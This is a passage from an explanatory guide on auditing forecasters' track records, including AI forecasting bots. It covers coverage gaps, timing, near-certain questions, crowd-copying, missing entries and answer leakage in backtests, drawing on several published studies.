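Low coverage is the easiest to check. It takes two figures, the share of questions a forecaster answered and the share of days on which they had a forecast standing. The easy-question forecaster answered 50% of the questions. The late forecaster answered all of them but had a forecast standing on only 10% of the days. The rivals' coverage matters as well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot running Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 7%. It was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than 75% of the questions, so 500 of the 514 entrants it beat had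 answered 75% or fewer.

Forecasts may be bunched near resolution because the adviser waited to answer, or because only the short questions have resolved so far. In the second case, the record can change quickly. Good Judgment reported that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April. One useful figure to ask for is the share of each question's duration that had passed when the adviser first answered.

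The client can find near-certain questions by sorting the record by the crowd forecast. These questions also make calibration charts look better than they should. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. Someone who says 1% on every question is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to the rest is worse calibrated but knows more, and has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). The client should also sort by topic. Sports contracts made up more than half of the test set that Tao and colleagues used, and on those the models came within 0.004 of the market. Almost all of their shortfall against the market was on other subjects.

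Closeness to the crowd is the sign of copying most likely to mislead. The honest forecaster in the example matches the crowd exactly on a quarter of question-days and is only five percentage points away on average. This forecaster differs from a copier because their disagreements with the crowd are right. When their forecast is blended with the crowd's, the best weight on their disagreements is 1. By contrast, Tao and colleagues found that even a blend that leaned toward the market did worse than the market alone, so the models' disagreements did not help.

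Missing entries can distort a record more than any of these. Deleting one surprise from the honest forecaster's ten questions raises the total by at least 0.085, more than double the expected total of 0.0375. The client should ask how many questions the adviser received, answered and saw resolved, and find the reason for every difference. Some gaps have innocent explanations. The Polymarket study *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* started from the 1,000 most-traded markets and could use 679, because the rest lacked a Yes/No result or a price from about a week before. It states that its results describe heavily traded markets, not the whole platform.

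None of these signs would expose a record built from past questions with leaked answers. Tao and colleagues took 60 settled questions and repeated the searches they had run while the questions were open, asking only for pages from before the original date. Depending on the search service, the results nearly revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 using the original results from one service. With the repeated searches, it scored 0.137 on that service and 0.080 on the service that leaked the most, far better than the market did on the live questions. If an adviser beats the market by that much on past questions, the most likely explanation is a leak.
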